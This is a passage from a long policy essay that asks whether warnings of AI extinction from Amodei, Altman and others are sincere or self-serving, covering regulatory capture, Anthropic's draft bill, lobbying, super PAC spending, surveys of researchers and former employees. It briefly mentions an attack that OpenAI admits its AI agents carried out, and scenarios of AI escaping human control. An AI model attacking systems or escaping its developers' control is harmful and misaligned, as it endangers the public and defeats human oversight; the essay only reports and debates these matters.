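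Amodei doesn't fit this theory well. In May 2025 he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a harm to living voters. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the prediction annoyed White House staff. Calo's belief that action on extinction would be cheap also looks less plausible now, since Amodei is asking for limits on the pace of AI progress, which could cost his company a lot of money.

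### Rules that rivals cannot afford

*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". National Review's worry about "virtual utilities" is a milder version of the same charge.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Law Proofing the Future* that a few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each of the many people it harms loses only a little, so the companies organise and the public doesn't. Regulators of new technology also know less than the industry and have to ask it for guidance. Suppose a law required every AI developer to pass a $10 million safety audit. Anthropic could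 pay for it with a few hours' revenue, but most start-ups would have to close.

The people warning about AI can gain from being believed without any of them being hypocrites. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought drinking was sinful, and the bootleggers liked them because the legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's account to AI and casts the safety advocates as the Baptists.

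The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers concedes more than critics may want. It treats the advocates as sincere, and it leaves open whether their rule is a good one, since a Sunday closing law could be wise or foolish whether or not bootleggers profit from it. It also needs adjusting for Anthropic, whose founders could both sincerely support a rule and profit from it.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, he thinks powerful incumbents could exploit them for economic or political advantage, and he describes the injustices that would follow. Safety is a good cover for a private purpose because few politicians want to vote against it. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central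 AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives equal weight to the risk that lawyers, universities and the health industry might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

#### What experts feared in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked specialists about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Under their definition, capture occurs only when industry has influenced a policy and the result is against the public interest, so a company that persuades lawmakers to pass a good law hasn't captured them.

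Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States, Britain and the EU. He showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

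Agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, which gives Kayser-Bril some support. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' management of information in nine. Seven interviews covered the media, and seven covered the high status that policymakers grant to people in the industry.

The interviews give Sacks very little support. Most of the interviewees worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none at all, through exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, or attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act. Most also thought that nobody had yet captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and people who have just read a list of mechanisms will tend to name items on it, so the counts show what experts found plausible rather than how often it happened. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*,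 Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for actual cases and found 249 in 100 news articles, which they sorted into 27 patterns. But journalists seldom write about harmless influence, so these counts don't show how common capture is either.

Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies and investors who complain of regulatory capture, because the complaint helps them avoid regulation. A LessWrong post calls this tactic *reverse regulatory capture*. It works better the more the public distrusts big companies.

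#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 critics got concrete evidence of what Anthropic wanted. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal law in Congress, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluators.

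Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. There would have to be a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

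This law largely exempts small companies, whereas Sacks's theory predicts one that crushes them. The June 2026 framework behind it covers developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, also spares smaller providers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

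The draft's clearest private benefit is protection from the government. In June, federal officials had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, they would have needed a judge and evidence of an imminent disaster to do that.

Some of the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill were risk advocates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company's policy team of choosing its business interests over safety. He thought the bill might be no better than doing nothing, because it would override useful state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, especially on the government's power to write new rules and shut models down in an emergency. He also offered an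 innocent explanation, that people who care about safety might not trust the president with those powers.

Anthropic's position on state laws had also changed. In May 2025 it lobbied Congress against a ban on state AI regulation. In June 2026 it still wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but four months later it was proposing a federal law that its own allies called weak. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the company had accepted since 2024 that a very strong federal standard could override state law. He promised to revise the bill's wording to leave states a larger role. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

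Anthropic's interests probably shaped its proposal, pushing it in the direction Wei's interviewees feared. A legislator who takes this seriously should write a tougher law than Anthropic asks for, but Sacks and Trump use the same suspicion to argue for no law.

Amodei disputes that self-interest explains Anthropic's conduct. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, had listed nine complaints about the company, including the draft bill, deals for $500 billion in computing power, and a new safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitment to stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. In a reply that Mowshowitz prints in full, Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled some of these better, including the bill. He then lists decisions that he says cost the company money. It delayed the general release of its Mythos models from February until June,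 it filters biology questions so strictly that competitors advertise their laxer models, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

These claims come from an interested party, but outsiders can check several of them. Amodei himself points out that Calvin could find a selfish motive for each one. A critic who counts both costly and profitable acts as proof of self-interest is no longer testing his theory.

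OpenAI's formal position has changed less. It wants regulation only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Altman now says he agrees with Amodei about slowing down, but in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, in Massachusetts and elsewhere. He said technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. On 29 September both companies joined a White House pledge to regulate themselves.

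### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 that summer, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from federal filings that Anthropic spent $2.11 million between July and September 2026, compared with $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for Nvidia. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's total, which is higher than the sum of the three filings because the companies use different accounting methods.

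All three amounts were records, but they are ordinary for the industry. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The filings list the subjects of lobbying but not which side each company took. Anthropic's filing lists AI provisions in a child safety bill and a proposal to make data centre developers pay for their own electricity, and the company could have been for or against either.

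Election spending is far larger, and it is easier to tell who is on which side. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 and supports candidates who oppose a patchwork of state AI laws, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The Los Angeles Times traces $25 million of its support to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the group.

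Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, though the gift may still have freed other donors' money for that purpose. Most news outlets had assumed the gift would pay for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them until a reporter asked. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

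The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated this total from campaign finance records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures. The networks spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and ran unsuccessfully for Congress.

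The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors and treats it as one industry's effort to buy policy. That is a fair complaint about American elections, but the combined total obscures that the donors opposed each other. Most of the money whose source is public came from people who want lighter rules.

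### Posts and money for allies

The remaining theory concerns a movement rather than a company. Curi and Caputo report that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 said effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a much more detailed version in October. It claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

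Many of the ties it lists are real. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter that about 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed on 28 July. Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn founded. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack, and all three of their named investigators had earlier worked with effective altruist organisations. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, is married to Paul Christiano.

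The Review pays too little attention to one of these ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and his fund is among Redwood's largest donors, so Redwood was investigating OpenAI with support from an investor in OpenAI's main rival. Readers of the investigation should know about this connection. The central fact doesn't depend on Redwood, though, because OpenAI admitted that its agents carried out the attack.

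The Review's other links are weak. It mentions that Guidelight's Page Hedley worked from 2024 to 2025 for a charity that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation, but Bankman-Fried's companies had collapsed in 2022. It notes whom Redwood's founder used to date. It connects Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to Anthropic because he donated to a super PAC that Public First Action supports, apparently unaware that Anthropic had barred the use of its own gift in federal elections. It also treats as significant that two congressmen who introduced AI bills after the attack had received donations from Anthropic, but one of them, Jay Obernolte, also had the backing of Leading the Future. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, co-founded the Review, so the same method would count against it too.

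The evidence of planned publicity is better, at least for Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on a social media account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three people reposted him within 15 minutes, including Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe. A communications firm that has worked with other prominent risk advocates was seeking interviews for him the next day, according to Wilcox (2026), in an opinion piece for The Blaze. Coxon clearly had help from people who wanted his warning to spread. His resignation was therefore less spontaneous than it looked, which matters to anyone who was moved by its spontaneity but has no bearing on whether he was right about his employers.

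The Review then admits that a slowdown might reduce the risk, but asks whether AI safety is "merely an instrument" that diverts attention from the network's ultimate motives, which it never names. To support this, it would need messages planning the campaign before the attack, or evidence of payments for particular statements or of an arrangement between Coxon and Amodei, but it has none of these. Nobody in the alleged network caused the attack, and people who had worried about such an event for years could be expected to react quickly when one occurred.

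The supposed conspirators also oppose one another, which would be strange if they were working together. Coxon attacked Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Calvin, who helped spread Coxon's message, published his nine complaints about Anthropic a few weeks later. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, while they were fighting each other in court over OpenAI.

A more modest claim would survive these objections. Funders who believe in AI risk pay for research, advocacy and journalism about it. Wilcox notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in major newsrooms. People whose careers depend on such funders will find it hard to conclude that the danger is small. A policymaker who hears the same warning from five groups with one donor should not count it as five independent opinions.

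### People who gain when the warnings fail

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae, and it lobbies on export controls, which limit where it can sell its chips. Its market value is about $6 trillion. If governments slowed the building of larger models, Nvidia would lose customers, so Huang's cheerful message about AI deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's alarming one. Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, so Huang has a financial interest in Amodei's company too.

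The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested heavily in AI and helps fund Leading the Future. One of its partners, Martin Casado, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only when they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has accused supporters of AI rules of seeking regulatory capture, and Wei and colleagues list the firm among those whose accusations seem self-serving.

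Yann LeCun also stands to gain from being believed. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his accusation in 2023, and has since left to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models. He dismisses the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He has also long argued that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and his company benefits if investors agree. But he held that view before he had a company to promote, just as the Amodeis had their fears before they had one.

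Several calls for caution about regulation have come from scientists who did not disclose their interests to readers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name the companies.

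Casper and colleagues compare calls to wait for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's demand for more research. They print a 1965 statement defending tobacco beside a 2024 letter against a California AI bill to show how similar the two sound. The similarity proves little by itself, since honest scientists also ask for more evidence. But waiting has a drawback here that it doesn't have in ordinary research, because without disclosure rules the companies decide how much evidence anyone else will see. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as mandatory reporting. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could support those rules too, if they want the question answered.

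## The case for weighing the warnings whoever gives them

Scott Alexander, a blogger who criticised OpenAI's plans for openness when the company was new, rejects the theories that companies warn of extinction to advertise AI, to distract from its present harms or to capture their regulators. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls them all "clearly false" for three reasons. Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the people inside them, the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business plans.

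Alexander is replying to people who think the warnings are a trick. His reasons apply less to the milder suspicion that sincere people tend to believe what suits them. He is also part of the dispute, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former insiders he cites.

### Researchers outside the companies

His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people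 it had invited by mistake.

The survey asked them how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents got a version limited to the next 100 years, and others a version limited to disasters caused by humans losing control of AI. On the general version, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

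Alexander reports these figures correctly, but they can't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. That would require comparing the two groups, and the survey probably reached few insiders, because frontier AI companies publish less and less at the venues it drew on. AI Impacts did compare industry with academia in the 2023 round. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that both groups had a median of at least 5%, so one group could still be much more worried than the other. "Industry" also includes many firms that have nothing to do with the race.

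The survey does at least show that many researchers who don't work for the AI companies take the danger seriously, which counts against the view that the companies invented it.

Critics have questioned even this survey evidence. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, which could attract worried respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people.

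The meaning of the numbers is less clear. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098, though the two questions sound much the same. In another study, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of small risks, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that researchers have seen this effect only once. Still, a senator should not treat 10% as a measurement, though she can use the survey to reject the claim that only people with shares in AI companies are afraid.

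She also cannot use it to support a slowdown. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% of the researchers chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Portfolio notes that 83% considered deepfakes and other false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. That counts somewhat against the distraction theory, because fear of extinction has evidently not stopped these researchers from worrying about nearer problems.

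Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today. He may be right, but there is little evidence. The news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll can't show a trend because its sample was small and its question differed from the one behind the earlier numbers.

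#### Hinton and Bengio

Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn about AI, while the third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company". This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade before he left in 2023, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. Bengio fits the description better. He stayed at his university in Montreal, although he co-founded a start-up, Element AI, which has since been sold.

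As far as anyone has shown, neither man now has an AI company's stake in the rules, but the AI race depends on methods they developed. Their example is therefore good evidence against the charge that the warnings come from people who profit by them, but it does little to answer Kiros, who distrusts the people who "got us into this mess". An inventor may also overrate his invention, because the thought that it could end the human race, though it must be terrible, makes his life's work seem important.

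Other independent experts are unconvinced. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science and teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus that kills everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares the task to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. By contrast, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Neither is repeating a company's position, so their disagreement has to be settled by looking at what AI can do.

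### Warnings that came before the companies

On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. The transcript runs to 62 pages. He did not work in technology at the time. Taking part doesn't commit anyone to a particular view, but it is hard to explain as marketing for a company he founded eight years later.

His statements from 2017 are more informative. In a podcast that July, when he was an employee on OpenAI's small safety team, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. "Can we make them cooperate as well?" he asked about the organisations that would join later. "My hope is that we can." The same year he hired Page Hedley, the lawyer who now helps lead Guidelight, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed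 a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

So Amodei's remedy, like his diagnosis, goes back years. The 2017 plan closely resembles the last two steps of his 2026 essay, in which companies agree on limits and governments then seek an international understanding. This makes it hard to argue that he devised the remedy to protect Anthropic. Between the plan and the essay, however, he responded to the failure of cooperation by founding another competitor. He grew rich from a different part of his thinking, the belief that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, and nothing he said in 2013 or 2017 removes the suspicion that self-interest shaped that belief.

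Elon Musk's early warnings are just as well documented. In August 2014, more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk over that year and asked him to tone down his warnings, because he worried that lawmakers would come to think of companies like Facebook as dangerous. Musk was not a complete outsider, though, because he had been an early investor in DeepMind.

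Sam Altman's case is weaker. In a February 2015 blog post, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he proposed an AI project to Musk, and that June he said AI would probably end the world, but there would be "great companies" before it did. He may well have believed what he wrote in February, but he was so close to founding OpenAI that the post's date proves little.

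Altman's public statements about the risk have also changed since then. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, point this out in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that when Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he left out the threat to human existence and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Two weeks later he signed the public statement about extinction. By November he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

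Alexander's claim that the leaders have been giving "the exact same warnings" is therefore fair for Amodei but overstates Altman's consistency. A critic could say that Altman talked about danger while OpenAI needed donors and idealistic recruits, and talked about it less once OpenAI needed customers. Altman could also have changed his mind as he learned how the systems behaved, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

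The early statements also have an innocent explanation that gives little support to the warnings. In 2013 few people expected AI to transform the world within their lifetimes, and those who did had the best reason to go into the field. Suppose one computer scientist in a hundred held this belief, and nearly all founders of AI companies came from that group. The founders would then agree almost completely, but only because people with that belief had chosen the job. Something similar applies to their staff. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger wrote in support of Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He was probably right about his colleagues' sincerity, but Anthropic attracted people who already feared AI, so its many worried employees can't be counted as independent judges of the risk.

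### Whether fear sells AI

If talk of extinction were ordinary marketing, other companies that sell AI would probably use it too. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this at the end of 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. Only Elon Musk had explicitly acknowledged the danger of extinction, whereas the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all done so publicly.

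The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, thought the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation without answering the question about extinction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, which also just performs its function. Nvidia did not seem to need dramatic warnings to attract investors, since its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

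There were exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai told an interviewer that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. But the general pattern is clear enough to rule out the idea that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear.

Fear could still help a start-up. Microsoft sells software to cautious businesses and has little to gain by frightening them. OpenAI in its early years had to persuade donors to pay for research and scientists to turn down Google, and a story about the fate of humanity may have helped with both. The better test is how the leaders' message changed as the start-ups grew. Altman became more cheerful, and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how wonderful a world with powerful AI could be. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators.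 If he is right, large investors prefer to hear less about extinction, and the leaders who resumed their warnings in 2026 went against that preference.

Reports that AI companies discourage employees from voicing their fears also suggest that the warnings are not advertising. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews about extinction risk with people from the companies, most of them former employees. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says this is because current employees face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers often soften their words for the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. A company that used fear as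 advertising would have no reason to silence its employees or soften its warnings. However, these are the impressions of two people who want the warnings to be believed, and Hubinger spoke up while he was still employed.

The conduct of most AI companies is evidence against the capture theory, which holds that they want safety rules in order to crush smaller rivals. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. If they had wanted such rules, they would have had good reason to support the bill. This argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, the company critics usually have in mind, because it eventually wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

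Amodei went further at the end of November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he published a second essay with five principles for legislation. He proposed a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Disclosing a delay would be an odd choice if he wanted to excite new shareholders. But outsiders can't tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic, or whether the company would have needed some of that time anyway.

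Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) draws a much more cynical conclusion from the same essay. It argues that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from organisations funded by Anthropic's investors, founders and friends. A law could meet this objection to the choice of auditors by barring those with such ties. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is just as hostile. It grants that most "doomers" are sincere but objects that they consider only themselves fit to be in charge. Alexander's three reasons do not answer this criticism, because a person can be honest, hold the same view for thirteen years and hurt his own company's share price while still wanting too much power.

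His third reason also has a gap. Companies sometimes pursue foolish plans, so the fact that a plot would have been stupid makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### People who left

Former employees are useful witnesses because they usually gave something up to leave and are no longer under pressure to please their employer. How much they gave up varies a great deal.

Hinton said he gave up his post at Google to speak freely. He was 75, so he gave up the last years of his career. Whether he kept any Google shares is not public.

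Kokotajlo took a larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him about $2 million in equity. After the agreements became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who had refused to sign, so he may have kept his shares. He could not have known this when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence of sincerity. But he now directs a non-profit that forecasts AI's dangers and says there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, so his career would suffer if he came to think the danger was small.

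Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity by resigning from Anthropic. None of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he lost only the prospect of owning them, and he kept his equity in OpenAI. That prospect was still worth a lot, and someone who wanted only money and attention could have waited two months for the first shares to vest and then resigned.

Others made different sacrifices. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in September because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) in TIME under his own name. In it, he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

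Paul Christiano is harder to place. Alexander lists him among the leavers because he left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, but he had helped to invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and by November 2026 he was on OpenAI's board. His warnings did not soften. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him in September warning of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Two months later, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, he saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that timelines this short are unusual even among people who fear AI.

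These people kept the belief after their salaries ended, but their cases don't show how common that is, because someone who leaves an AI company without fearing extinction rarely makes headlines. Alexander says there are dozens more like them, but he doesn't say how many people left in total. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove. A policymaker who gives weight to Kokotajlo because he knows OpenAI from the inside and has left it should give Khlaaf weight for the same reasons.

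### Whether motives matter at all

Yudkowsky and Soares think most of this discussion is beside the point. They are cynical about the heads of AI companies, whom they accuse of saying different things to different audiences. But they argue that whether an executive can raise money by talking about danger has no effect on how a very intelligent machine would behave. To find out whether such a machine would be dangerous, they say, people have to examine the arguments about AI itself.

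The logic is sound, and it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. They have a book to sell, and MIRI depends on donors who share their fears, but neither fact makes their arguments worse. By their own account, they opposed the companies from the beginning, warning Altman and Musk before the two founded OpenAI and advising Amodei against his plan to make AI systems ever larger.

However, most legislators can't assess a technical argument about the goals of a future machine, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Four researchers from METR, the group that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded in November that progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence, which its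 co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic found too much missing from the report, and that METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence. Anyone who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's advice will therefore find evidence they can't check, and will have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen it.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a practical answer. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, argues that Congress can no longer put off regulation when the warnings come from researchers inside the leading companies and from two of their chief executives as well as from outsiders. He wants three things from Congress:

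- Companies would have to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and preserve the logs.
- Independent auditors would have guaranteed access and would work with government examiners. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them, and only within the limits it set.
- Binding standards would cover risky internal tests, and companies would have to be more open about how they use AI to develop AI.

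Carson makes too much of the agreement among insiders. Coxon, Amodei and Altman had all worked at OpenAI, and they spoke within days of one another after the same attack. Carson also has a tie to Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group he helped launch.

But very little in his proposals depends on trusting Amodei or Carson. An airline has to report a near miss whether or not its chief executive is honest about safety, and investigators learn from the report either way. Several years of compulsory incident reports and preserved logs would be a good way to find out whether the warnings are exaggerated.

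## The case for hearing them as witnesses but not letting them decide

Evan Greer accepts the executives' warning but wants Congress to take its advice from other people. Her full statement, Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), also says the rules shouldn't undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, or entrench the largest companies.

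The executives would make poor advisers on both points. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models, so they lose customers to free alternatives. But Greer's group has a settled view of its own. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may want strict limits on open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Melat Kiros sounds stricter. In the post that Common Dreams quoted, she also told Congress to "guard against ANY corporate influence". Taken literally, this would rule out even testimony, since a company's true and alarming testimony is also influence. But she was complaining about companies regulating themselves, so she probably meant that they should not write or choose the rules.

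The people who supply facts for a law need not also draft it or vote on it. After a bridge collapses, investigators want to hear from the engineer who designed it, because nobody knows the structure better, but they don't let him write the findings. Greer would treat Amodei and Altman the same way. Neither votes in Congress, so in practice her position would mostly stop their companies from drafting laws, which Anthropic did a month later, and keep them off the bodies that advise on those laws.

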